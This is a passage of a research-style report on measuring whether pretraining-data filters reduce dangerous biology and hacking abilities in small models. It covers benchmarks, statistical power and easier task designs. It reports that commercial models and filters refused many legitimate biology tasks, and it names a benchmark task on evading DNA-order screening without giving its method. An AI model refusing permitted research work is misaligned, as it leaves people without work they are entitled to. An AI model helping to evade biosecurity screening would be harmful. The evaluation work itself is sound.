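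None of these studies tested an academic model like those used in filtering experiments. Such a model is weaker than the commercial ones and has no training in using tools, so it would probably solve very few puzzles, even the high-school ones. It is most likely to score above the floor on the cyber test that uses single commands with partial scores.

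## Placing small models on biology planning tasks

Biology planning is harder to score than a hacking puzzle, where a program can instantly check whether the agent found the hidden text. A biology plan succeeds or fails in a laboratory, often days later and at some expense, so most tests grade what the model writes instead. An experiment usually has several acceptable plans, so grading requires an expert or a marking scheme that experts wrote. Researchers also can't publish their most relevant tasks in full, because a realistic test of dangerous planning could help someone who wanted to cause harm.

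These obstacles favour simple questions. *LifeSciBench*, which presents 750 tasks that experts wrote for OpenAI, observes that most biology benchmarks ask narrow questions that test only knowledge, whereas real research often involves ambiguity and several judgement calls.

### From facts to laboratory work

The easiest tests to run are factual ones such as WMDP-Bio. The next level of tests uses protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. *LabCompiler* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks test protocol troubleshooting by having the model answer multiple-choice questions, spot errors or put steps in order. Its own test gives the model a faulty protocol with no suggested corrections, and the model has to fix the faults without changing the rest.

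Other tests are closer to everyday laboratory work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar and Singhal, 2026) uses 149 changes that scientists made to published protocols during real experiments. The model must propose a suitable change and earns points for each element of a correct answer. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. According to *K-Bench* (2026), this design is more realistic but lacks a clean answer key.

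Researchers can also grade a whole plan automatically if they restrict what the model may write. *BioPlanner* (2023) turned protocols into pseudocode, an outline written like a computer program. The model received a short description of the experiment and a list of permitted operations, and had to reconstruct the outline. The list makes grading much easier, but it also removes part of the planning task, since the model doesn't have to work out which operations the experiment needs.

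In the hardest tests, an agent uses software tools to produce something a laboratory could use, such as a DNA design or a program for a robot. Results for small models come from tasks of intermediate difficulty, in which the model reads or writes harmless protocols without tools.

### Small models on harmless protocols

In *BioProBench*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 27,000 published protocols into several kinds of test. One kind consists of multiple-choice questions, each with five options, about details such as quantities. In another, the model has to say whether a step contains an error, which half the steps do. In a third, it has to put scrambled steps in order. Biologists reviewed a tenth of the items, and the test set has roughly 1,000 items of each kind.

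The table gives scores for three small models and GPT-5. The BioMistral scores come from Liu, Lv and colleagues. The other scores come from *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025).

| Test | Chance level | BioMistral-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a protocol | 20% | 21.1% | 47.1% | 50.6% | 70.6% |
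| Does this step contain an error? | 50% | 49.8% | 58.0% | 56.8% | 67.7% |
| All steps in the right order | depends on length | 4.2% | 22.5% | 28.6% | 48.9% |

The set-ups may have differed slightly, since versions of GPT-4o scored 63.5% on the questions in one study and 60.8% in the other. That difference is far too small to explain the gap between BioMistral and the Qwen models.

The two Qwen models score 27 and 31 points above chance on the questions, a wider margin than the *Deep Ignorance* baseline had on the robust subset of WMDP-Bio. Error detection is much less useful. Like whole Cybench challenges, it is unlikely to show the effect of a filter, because Qwen3-4B is only 8 points above chance and Qwen2.5-72B, with 18 times as many parameters, scored 56.1% in the same study.

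The number of errors a model catches also depends on how readily it flags steps as wrong. The published figures imply that Qwen3-4B caught about 40% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 24% of the correct steps, while Qwen3-8B caught about 21% and wrongly flagged about 8%. Their accuracy was nearly the same. If a filter changed how readily a model flags steps, the number of errors it caught could change a great deal with no change in its understanding of the protocols.

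Ordering comes closer to planning, because the model has to work out which steps depend on others. A random order of $n$ steps is right once in $n!$ attempts, which is about 4% for four steps and 0.1% for six. The small Qwen models are probably well above chance here. But exact order is an all-or-nothing score, so Liu, Lv and colleagues also report Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of steps that the model put in the right order and $D$ the number it put in the wrong order. Random ordering gives an average of zero. Qwen3-4B scored 0.52, which corresponds to about 76% of pairs in the right order, and GPT-5 scored 0.73, or about 87%.

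Results for BioMistral-7B, a model specialised for biomedical text, show why academic baselines should be read with caution. It gave unusable answers to 34% of the questions and 92% of the ordering tasks. If its score on the questions counted unusable answers as wrong, it got about 32% of the others right, which is well above chance. If the score excluded them, the model was guessing. Liu, Lv and colleagues suggest that procedural reasoning may emerge only in larger models. The Qwen results cast doubt on that as a rule about size, and BioMistral's formatting failures may explain much of its poor performance.

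Further training can raise these scores considerably. After Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on protocols, it scored 82.7% on the questions, well above GPT-5, and 49.1% on exact ordering, slightly above GPT-5. However, their training data partly overlapped with BioProBench, and they warn that it may have included some of the test answers.

Sun and colleagues also had models write complete protocols and compared them with reference versions. Averaged over nine measures of structure and wording, Qwen3-4B scored 29.1, Qwen3-8B 34.3 and GPT-5 32.8. Qwen3-8B probably doesn't plan experiments better than GPT-5. Sun and colleagues explain that reasoning models often wrote overly complex protocols, and their scoring penalises a protocol whose number of steps differs from the reference. Nobody carried out the protocols to test whether they worked. The small models score clearly above zero on this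 test, but filtering the pretraining data could change their scores by changing how they write.

A more basic drawback for filtering experiments is that these tests use harmless protocols. A filter aimed at weapons-related biology should leave most of this knowledge in place, so a good filter should barely lower scores. A large drop would suggest that the filter had removed too much ordinary biology. The tests are therefore useful for checking side effects but provide weak evidence about whether the filter reduced dangerous planning.

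### ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks much closer to dangerous biological work. Most of the researchers work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and they set out seven principles for such tests. A benchmark should measure abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, while revealing as little dangerous information as possible. It should test models as agents with suitable tools, and include a carefully specified human comparison. Scoring should be objective and fast enough to test many models. Together, benchmarks should cover varied abilities and successive steps on a path to harm.

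ABC-Bench has three tasks:

- Fragment Design tests whether an agent can design short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join into a given sequence.
- Screening Evasion tests whether an agent could get around the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.
- Liquid Handling Robot tests whether an agent can program a laboratory robot to carry out a standard DNA-joining procedure.

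The tasks correspond to some of the steps on a path to obtaining a hazardous DNA sequence. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues say that a set of tasks like this can help estimate whether a model could complete all the steps. But each task starts afresh, so an agent never has to work with its own earlier mistakes. The scores also include partial credit, so a score of 78% does not mean that the agent succeeds 78% of the time, and multiplying the three scores would not give its chance of completing the path.

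A program grades the agent's submission. For the robot task, it checks whether the code runs in a simulator and whether the agent chose the right materials, amounts and conditions. Comparing a baseline model with a filtered one would need many repeated runs, and automatic grading allows these without an expert. But an agent could earn partial credit for code that merely runs, so anyone using the test to judge a filter should report scores on the biological criteria separately.

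The researchers ran each of eight models ten times on each task and excluded refused samples from the scores. The table gives the mean scores, with the refusal rate in brackets where it was above 1%.

| Model | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 39% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71% (52% refused) | no score (90% refused) | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% (50% refused) | no score (all refused) | 100% |
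| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% (58% refused) | no score (all refused) | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% (28% refused) | no score (all refused) | 73% (10% refused) |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| Human experts | 33% | 22% | 20% |

None of these appears to be a small model. The Qwen3.5 family includes models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, but Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues describe all eight models they tested as frontier models, so their Qwen3.5 model was presumably one of the largest. Its scores aren't a sound estimate of how the small Qwen3.5 models would perform.

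The models did best on tasks with published methods and worst on Screening Evasion, which has no published protocol. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models apply established methods well but are weaker at solving new problems.

The human scores are surprisingly low. The experts had a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent experience, at least two years of Python programming, and up to five hours per task. Between 9 and 13 experts completed each task. Many made programming mistakes, and for two tasks an expert would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand instead of writing code. The experts also used an earlier version of the instructions, which gave more hints. This makes the comparison too rough to show that the agents are better biologists.

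The human results are a reason to interpret small models' low scores carefully. If trained biologists can score only 20% partly because of programming errors, a small model could score near zero while knowing a fair amount of biology. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues say that an agent can do most of the work in these tasks by writing code, provided it can find and understand the biology.

They also tested the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs from the kit's instructions and photographs of the robot, and a human assistant passed back any error messages until the program ran. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. This shows that a good simulated result can carry over to the laboratory, but three attempts are too few to establish a precise success rate, since a method that works half the time would succeed three times in a row in one case out of eight.

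The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulator. The researchers suspect that it did not always check its work before submitting in the simulated test, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept returning errors until the model fixed them. A low automatic score can therefore reflect a failure to check work. That is a weakness in acting as an agent, and it provides little evidence of how much biology the model knows.

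A filter might also leave performance on ABC-Bench largely unchanged. The Fragment Design and Liquid Handling Robot tasks use an ordinary, widely published technique, and a filter aimed at dangerous pathogens would probably leave text about it in the training data. In the robot task, the agent also gets the manual and can search the web. Screening Evasion is more directly about misuse, but the researchers withheld its instructions for safety reasons, so an outside group would need their cooperation to run it.

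### When a refusal looks like inability

Refusals can distort biology scores, as they distorted Claude Fable 5's score on Cybench. Claude Opus 4.6 refused every Screening Evasion sample, and counting those refusals as failures would have put it far below the older Claude Sonnet 4, which refused none.

Leaving refusals out avoids that mistake but creates a smaller one. Opus 4.6's perfect score on Fragment Design covers only the 42% of samples it didn't refuse. If the model refused the harder samples more often, its score is too high.

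Refusals are common even on legitimate work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 61 tasks adapted from published biology research. The refusal rate ranged from 7% to 74% across 16 combinations of model and scaffold. Most refusals came from the companies' safety filters, which can block a request before the model starts reasoning about it. For GPT-5.5, a filter blocked 40% of the tasks and the model itself refused another 4%. A single refusal partway through a long task can make the whole task fail, even if the agent had done everything correctly up to that point, so a whole-task score may make a refusal look like a lack of ability.

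A base model has no refusal training, but it may learn to refuse if the post-training that prepares it to act as an agent includes examples of refusals. A filtered model could then refuse less often than the baseline model because it doesn't recognise a subject as dangerous, and it might even score higher. Researchers should therefore count refusals separately for both models, including partial refusals.

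### Small models have no agentic score here

Small commercial models score well above chance on biology facts and on questions about harmless protocols, and they can put many steps in the right order. They do each of these tasks in a single answer, with the relevant material provided. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Liu, Lv and colleagues asked their small models to carry out a plan using laboratory software, and *ABC-Bench* reports no result for a model identified as small.

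Small models should therefore be listed as "not tested" on ABC-Bench. Their results on general planning with tools suggest that they would struggle, but some might score above zero with partial credit, and a model trained on protocols might do better. An academic baseline would probably do worse than any of them, and could fail for the same formatting reasons as BioMistral.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether a small baseline model scores above the floor on the two less sensitive tasks, because Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues published the instructions for both. If it did, comparing it with a filtered model would mostly show whether the filter had damaged ordinary laboratory skills. To measure a reduction in planning ability without using dangerous material, researchers would have to filter a harmless area of biology out of the pretraining data, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine,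 and then give the filtered and unfiltered models agentic tasks that depend on it.

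## Calculating whether a difference could be detected

A baseline model that scores a little above zero may still be useless for testing a filter, because scores vary by chance and a real fall on a short test can look the same as an unlucky run. Researchers should calculate how large a fall a given test could detect before they use thousands of processor hours on training. At first, they can estimate the baseline's score from a published model of similar size and training. Once they have trained the baseline, they can test it and repeat the calculation before training a filtered model.

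### What a score of zero rules out

Suppose a model has a chance $p$ of completing any one task of a certain kind. It will fail all of $n$ such tasks with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit for $p$ is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when nobody in a trial has a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and warns that seeing no cases does not show that a treatment is harmless. The 3 corresponds to a 95% confidence level, and at 99% it becomes about 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* argues for letting researchers choose levels other than 95%.

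Cybench has 40 challenges. If a model solves none of them, the upper limit on its success rate is about 7%. Two models could therefore both score 0 of 40 even if the data change had completely removed a 7% success rate.

The error bar that most evaluators report would hide this. It is calculated from the standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed score, so it has zero width when the score is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this wrongly suggests certainty. Karmakar and Chatterjee's intervals of 0% to 0% have the same defect. Bowyer's group recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both easy to calculate. For 0 of 40, these intervals have upper limits of 8.8% and 8.6%, slightly above 7% because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% beyond its upper end.

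### How many tasks a comparison needs

The number of tasks that each model has to attempt is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(p_1q_1 + p_2q_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the baseline model's true success rate, $p_2$ is the filtered model's, and $q_1 = 1-p_1$ and $q_2 = 1-p_2$ are the failure rates. The terms $p_1q_1$ and $p_2q_2$ measure how much single results vary by chance. The 7.84 is $(1.96+0.84)^2$. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, which is detecting an effect when the filter did nothing, at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size, at 80%.

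The formula applies when each model makes one attempt at separately chosen tasks. It is a special case of one that Miller (2024) gives in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. When the number of tasks is fixed, Miller recommends solving the formula for the detectable difference, which researchers can use to decide whether the test is worth running.

If a filter halves the baseline's score, the formula simplifies to $n \approx 47/p_1 - 39$. The table shows the result for four baseline scores. Its last column gives the number of tasks needed in the most favourable case, where both models attempt the same tasks and the filtered model solves half of the tasks the baseline solved and no others.

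| Baseline score | Filtered score | Tasks per model | Same tasks, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | about 80 | about 40 |
| 21.1% | 10.6% | about 185 | about 75 |
| 7.6% | 3.8% | about 580 | about 210 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 | about 1,600 |

The second and third scores come from two 4-billion-parameter models on Cybench's 171 subtasks, one with specialised training and one without. By the general formula, 171 subtasks are slightly too few to reliably detect a halving in the specialised model's score and far too few for the ordinary model's. With Cybench's whole challenges, of which there are only 40, a baseline model would have to solve about 60% for a halving to be reliably detectable, and no small model comes close to that.

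The 91 usable high-school puzzles look better, because Qwen3-8B solved 41.8% of them, and at that rate the formula gives a requirement of only about 75 puzzles to detect a halving of the score. But if 15 of those percentage points came from flags that the agent found without an attack, a filter that halved its real hacking success would lower the score only to about 28%. Detecting that smaller drop would take nearly 200 puzzles.

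### Very low counts

The formula uses a bell curve to approximate the distribution of scores, which works poorly when a model solves only a handful of tasks. Exact tests count the possible outcomes instead. For two models that attempted the same tasks, McNemar's exact test uses only the tasks that one model solved and the other didn't. If the filter had no effect, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either model, like a coin toss. Five tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, and six do 3.1% of the time.

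So at the 5% level the baseline model must solve at least six tasks that the filtered model fails, even if the filtered model solves none that the baseline fails. To have an 80% chance of seeing six, researchers need a filter and a task suite for which the expected loss is about eight tasks. The last column of the table is based on this requirement. If the models attempted different tasks, Fisher's exact test applies, and in suites of 40 or more tasks it also requires the baseline to solve at least six when the filtered model solves none.

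A baseline model that solves five tasks or fewer therefore cannot show a significant fall, even with a perfect filter. The small models in *Cyber-Zero* solved at most four university puzzles and at most two Cybench challenges, so neither set could have shown a filter's effect. Qwen3.5-4B got 13 subtasks right. If a filter halved that score, the model would lose six or seven subtasks, and the test would detect the drop about 63% of the time in the best case.

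### Tasks that resemble each other

All these numbers assume that the tasks are independent, and Cybench's subtasks are not. They come from 40 challenges, and an agent that misunderstands a challenge is likely to miss several of its questions. The standard correction divides the number of questions by the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of questions from each source and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same source. Cybench has about 4.3 subtasks per challenge. If $\rho$ were 0.2, which is only an assumption, the 171 subtasks would be worth about 103 independent ones.

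The correction can be large. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on problems made by changing the details of templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation (a measure of its typical distance from the average) of 2.7 points. With 100 problems from 10 templates, it was 9.2 points, so the smallest detectable difference would be more than three times as large.

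Qiu also predicted most of this growth from a pilot on 15 other questions. On SWE-bench Verified, public results from ten earlier systems predicted the spread for a typical new system. A group planning a filtering experiment could use existing results in the same way. Software such as *evalci* (2026) makes the calculations easier. Miller found that correcting for related questions can more than triple a standard error.

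### Long chains

A moderate effect can be almost undetectable if we measure only whether the model completes a long task. Suppose a task has 32 steps, as many as AISI's simulated company network, and the baseline model passes each step 80% of the time. It then completes $0.8^{32}$, or about 0.08%, of its attempts. If a filter lowers the chance at each step to 75%, the model completes about 0.01%.

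That is an eightfold fall, but by the formula, detecting it takes about 14,600 attempts per model. The baseline would finish around twelve of them and the filtered model one or two. If the researchers graded separate steps instead, they would be comparing success rates of 80% and 75%, which takes about 1,100 graded steps per model.

Detecting the difference between the models would take only 34 runs if the agent could try every step in each run. If every run instead ended at the first failure, the baseline would complete 4 steps on average and the filtered model 3, and detecting that difference would take about 250 runs per model. Researchers can avoid most of the extra runs by starting the agent at different points in the attack.

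### A halved time horizon

The time-horizon curve gives a similar result. Suppose a filter halves the horizon of a model like GPT-2, from 2 seconds to 1 second, and the model's success falls with task length at a slope of 0.6 per natural-log unit of human time.

| Length of task | Baseline model | Filtered model | Independent tasks needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 44% | 34% | about 380 |
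| 1 hour | 1.1% | 0.7% | about 10,000 |

The slope of 0.6 is an assumption, and it gives a low estimate of the number of long tasks needed. The results of Kwa and colleagues imply a slope of about 0.86, which would reduce the number of 3-second tasks needed to about 195 and increase the number of one-hour tasks needed to about 38,000.

METR's 66 one-step tasks are too few to detect the halving even at 3 seconds, and a larger set of one-step tasks would still provide little evidence about planning.

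### Repeated attempts are not new tasks

When a suite is too small, running every task many times helps up to a point, because an agent's results vary from one attempt to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models with two scaffolds. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. The problem is worse on very small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) notes that one more correct answer on a 30-question mathematics exam raises the score by 3 points.

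Repeats do not, however, reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks. If a suite happens to contain tasks that suit the baseline model, running them a hundred times will measure its advantage on those tasks very precisely and still mislead about other tasks. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Repeats then remove at most two thirds of the variance, so 40 tasks with any number of repeats give no more precision than 120 tasks with one attempt each.

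The limit also applies when comparing two models. In another of Miller's examples, which uses 198 questions, increasing the attempts per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited attempts would reduce it only to 6.6 points.

In Karmakar and Chatterjee's planning tier, one model failed all 125 runs, but those runs covered only five different tasks. Applied to the runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.4% on the model's success rate, but only for those five tasks. For the share of similar tasks the model could ever solve, the sample size is five and the exact upper limit is 45%.

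Some researchers try to remove the randomness by setting the model's temperature, which controls how varied its output is, to zero. Bjarnason and his colleagues still measured a standard deviation above 1.5 points at that setting. Miller advises against it because it can increase the differences between questions, which repeats can't average out. For example, a question the model would answer correctly 60% of the time may become one it always gets right, and one it would answer correctly 40% of the time may become one it always gets wrong.

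### Variation between training runs

Adding tasks or attempts can't show how much of the difference between two models comes from chance in training. A model starts from random parameter values and processes its documents in a random order, so two models trained on the same data end up slightly different. With one baseline run and one filtered run, researchers can't separate this variation from the effect of the filter.

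Using the same random starting values for both models doesn't solve the problem, because a filter still changes which documents the model sees and when. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the loss (the training measure of prediction error) among models with 300 million parameters was 0.0082 when both the starting values and the order of the data changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed.

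*ReScraper* (2026), a study of ways to clean web text, includes a comparison that closely resembles a filtering experiment. The researchers trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each of two versions of the text. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of just under 0.004, and every run on the better text scored higher than every run on the other. Five runs per version were clearly enough to detect this difference of 0.012, but one run per version would not have been, because the smallest detectable difference would have been about 0.015.

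Results from larger models also vary between training runs, and they vary more on single tests than on averages over many tests. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of adding a stage of artificial data before ordinary pretraining. Across three runs per condition with 3-billion-parameter models, the average benefit stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points. On a grammar test, the measured effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, and the score of the model without the artificial data varied by 1.6 points between runs. Someone with a single pair of runs could have concluded that the data either harmed or helped the model's grammar.

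*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a 1.6-billion-parameter model. The researchers repeated the last tenth of training with three different samples of text. The average over ten tests moved by 0.2 points, while one test moved by 1.7. Full repeats would probably vary more, since these three models shared the first 90% of their training. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports swings in accuracy of 2 to 4 points for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Those models were already at the floor on the simplest two-step reasoning problems, where they did no better than guessing.

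Occasionally a whole training run goes wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained nine new copies of the model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most behaved very consistently, but a few were outliers. If the only baseline were an outlier, every comparison with it would be spoiled.

If identically trained models have scores with a standard deviation of $s$, and researchers train $r$ models of each kind, the detectable difference is at least

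$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{r}} \approx \frac{4s}{\sqrt r}$$

even with unlimited tasks. With $s$ at 1 point, that is 4 points for one run each and 2 points for four runs each. The knowledge test in *Deep Ignorance* passes this check fairly comfortably. Two separately trained filtered models both scored about 9 points below the baseline on the robust subset, and for luck to explain a gap that wide, $s$ would probably have to be above 3 points. A 3-point fall from one pair of runs would be much less convincing.

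Scores on long tasks are likely to be more sensitive to small differences between training runs. If one run gives an agent a 97% chance of success at each of 20 steps and a repeat of the same run gives it 96%, the whole-task scores differ by about 10 percentage points.

Groups that can do only one run of each kind can still roughly estimate $s$ by testing the last few saved versions of each run, which requires no extra training. *Signal and Noise* trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks that varied most between runs were also those that varied most between the last few saved versions of a single run. This second kind of variation is only a stand-in for the first, though, and it is no use for a score stuck at zero.

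Post-training also adds variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between identical fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. This variation is practical to measure because researchers can repeat post-training several times from each pretrained model, but these repeats don't measure how much the pretraining runs vary.

### When to stop

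Researchers should first write down the smallest drop in score that would support their claim. If they claim the filter removes most of an ability, this might be half the gap between the baseline model's score and the floor, which is the score a model can get by chance or by other means that don't require the dangerous ability. They should then calculate the smallest difference they could detect with the number of independent tasks and training runs their budget allows.

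Suppose researchers want to show that a filter halves a model's score on Cybench's subtasks from a baseline of 7.6%, a fall of 3.8 points. By the general formula, a test with 171 independent subtasks can reliably detect a fall of about 6.2 points, or four fifths of the score, before allowing for related subtasks or variation between training runs. The test could support a claim that the filter removes nearly all of the ability, but a filter that removed half of it would usually appear to have no effect.

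If the smallest detectable difference is larger than the drop researchers need to show, adding tasks or training runs may make that drop detectable. But if the baseline score is too low to fall by that much, they should not use the test.

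## Making the tasks easier or the model better at acting

When a baseline model scores too low for a test to detect a reduction, researchers can sometimes get a usable score by making the task easier or the model a better agent. Which change helps depends on why the model fails. Researchers can't tell this from the score alone, so they should first read transcripts of failed runs.

### Finding the cause of a zero

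| Cause | What the transcript shows | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong command format | Sensible intentions that the scaffold cannot read | A simpler format or a more tolerant parser |
| Repeated failed calls | The same command and the same error, over and over | A different way of recording failures |
| Context overflow | Finished work done again, instructions ignored late in the run | Shorter prompts and tool outputs |
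| Refusal | The agent declines, sometimes partway through | Separate counts, and post-training data without refusals |
| Missing knowledge | The right next goal, pursued with wrong facts | A rerun with the missing fact in the prompt |
| Poor planning | Valid commands in an order that leads nowhere | Smaller tasks, or agent training |

Filtering dangerous text out of the pretraining data should mostly cause failures from missing knowledge, and perhaps from poor planning. Other causes of failure can keep both the filtered and unfiltered models at zero, whatever effect the filter had. Missing knowledge and poor planning can look alike in a transcript, but if a model succeeds once it is given the missing fact, it probably failed for lack of knowledge.

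*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured several of these causes in a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The model solved 42% of 24 short office tasks, with up to six steps for each. In 18% of its actions, it wrote prose where the scaffold expected a tool call, for instance saying it had cancelled a meeting without calling the tool to do so. Gumaan's 32-token limit cut off another 5% of its actions. Of the failed actions, 31% exactly repeated one that had already failed in the same run.

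The scaffold caused much of the repetition. Most scaffolds copy a failed command and its error message into the record. In six models with 0.135 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model more likely to write the same command again. When Gumaan compared four possible next commands, the failed command's share of the probability rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. Rewording the error message made almost no difference, but replacing the command with a short description of the failure removed most of the effect.

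Fixing a model's visible fault doesn't always raise its score. When Gumaan blocked Qwen2.5-0.5B from writing a failed command again, exact repeats fell from 31% to 8% of failed actions, but the model solved no more tasks. Telling the model not to repeat commands had no clear effect on repetition, yet the share of tasks solved rose to 58%, for reasons Gumaan could not identify.

Reading every transcript by hand is slow, so some researchers have a language model do part of it. For *ReX-MLE* (2025), a model read 60 records of agents working on medical imaging and marked which of 13 strategies each agent had used. It counted a strategy only if the record explicitly showed the agent carrying it out, not just planning it. *DataClawBench* (2026) uses a model to find the earliest milestone that a failed agent missed, while accepting valid routes that differ from the reference solution. In a filtering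 experiment, neither human nor model readers should know which transcripts come from the filtered model.

### Four ways to make the task easier

In an invented task, an agent has to repair a weather station's data feed. It must log in, find the faulty sensor, work out the sensor's data format, write a program to convert the data, and set the program to run every hour. Suppose the baseline model passes each step half the time. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous text, the researchers have removed documents about sensor data formats from the pretraining data, so the filtered model passes the third step only a quarter of the time.

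The table shows several ways to score the two models. The last column gives the number of runs each model needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming every run uses a new version of the task.

| What the researchers measure | Baseline model | Filtered model | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task, one attempt | 3.1% | 1.6% | about 1,470 |
| Average number of steps completed | 0.97 | 0.86 | about 1,860 |
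| Runs that complete step 3 | 12.5% | 6.3% | about 340 |
| Step 3 alone, with steps 1 and 2 supplied | 50% | 25% | about 55 |
| Hints needed to finish | 2.5 | 2.75 | about 310 |
| Whole task, at least one success in eight attempts | 22% | 12% | about 1,560 |
| Whole task, up to three tries at each step | 51% | 34% | about 120 |

Grading the steps takes little extra work, because the agent does the same task as before. But detecting the filter's effect from the average number of steps completed takes more runs here than detecting it from whole-task success, because most of the variation in the average comes from the first two steps, which the filter doesn't affect. Counting the runs that complete step 3 works much better, provided the researchers chose that step in advance based on what the filter removed. If the filter had instead lowered the success rate on every step from 50% to 40%, the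 average would have been the better measure, needing about 220 runs compared with 720 for whole-task success.

Supplying the earlier steps saves far more. The method goes back to Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind (2024), who divided a task into milestones and started the agent several times from a prepared state at each one. In the example, every run starts with the faulty sensor already found, so every run tests the step that matters. But someone has to build the prepared states, and the test no longer covers the agent's own attempts to reach them.

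Instead of preparing states, researchers can analyze only the runs that get far enough without them. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), for example, reports how often agents succeed at the final action among runs that finished the investigation and attempted an action. This works better for strong agents than for weak ones. Only a quarter of the baseline model's runs would reach step 3, so getting 55 usable runs would require about 220 in total. The usable runs would also come disproportionately from easier versions of the task, and if the filter affected the early steps too, the two models' usable runs would cover different versions.

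With hints, the agent works through the whole task and gets help only when it fails a step. The figures in the table assume that one hint is always enough. The total number of hints is a fairly insensitive measure, but counting only the hints given at step 3 takes about 55 runs. That is as few as supplying the steps takes, and with hints the agent continues from its own earlier work. The researchers should write the hints beforehand and give both models the same ones, because a person improvising help will probably help one model more than the other.

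Phuong and colleagues used a related method called expert best-of-N, in which a human expert picks the best of several actions the model proposes. One can measure this help in bits. Picking one of eight actions supplies at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, as much as the answers to three yes-or-no questions, while picking one of two supplies at most one bit. Adding up the bits accounts for the size of each hint, whereas a simple tally treats all hints as equal.

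Extra attempts are the easiest change to make and the least useful in this example. Allowing eight attempts raises the baseline model's score from 3% to 22%, but the comparison then takes about 195 groups of eight runs, slightly more runs in total than with single attempts. Real agents' scores can also rise sharply with more attempts. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained AgentFounder, a 30-billion-parameter web research agent that scored 31.5% on one set of search tasks with one attempt and 75.8% with 16, but a rise like that doesn't by itself make a test better at telling two models apart.

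Retries help much more if the agent keeps its progress. With up to three tries at each step, the example needs only about 120 runs, although each run takes longer. This assumes that the tries are independent, and Gumaan's results suggest that a small model's tries often aren't. Deleting the failed command and trying again was the worst arrangement Gumaan tested, with 80% exact repeats, because the model always chose its most probable output and so gave the same answer to the same prompt. Retrying this way would require some randomness in the output.

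Whether agents keep their progress also affects what a record of failures can establish. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has failed all ten of its attempts at each of four milestones. Under the paper's assumptions, if every failure sends the agent back to the start, evaluators could say with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at single milestones. If it keeps its progress, they could say this for only 10 attempts. Such a record can therefore support a limited claim that one model is safe, but if both models have the same record, it can't show whether the filter did anything.

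### Choosing and joining the steps

The main objection to making tasks easier is that a model might pass every step separately and still be unable to do the whole task. In the weather station example, the researchers chose and ordered the steps. An agent working alone would have to realise that the data format was the problem, and it would have to continue from whatever state it had left the machine in while looking for the fault. Supplying the plan could therefore hide damage to the model's ability to plan, as Cybench's subtask questions can.

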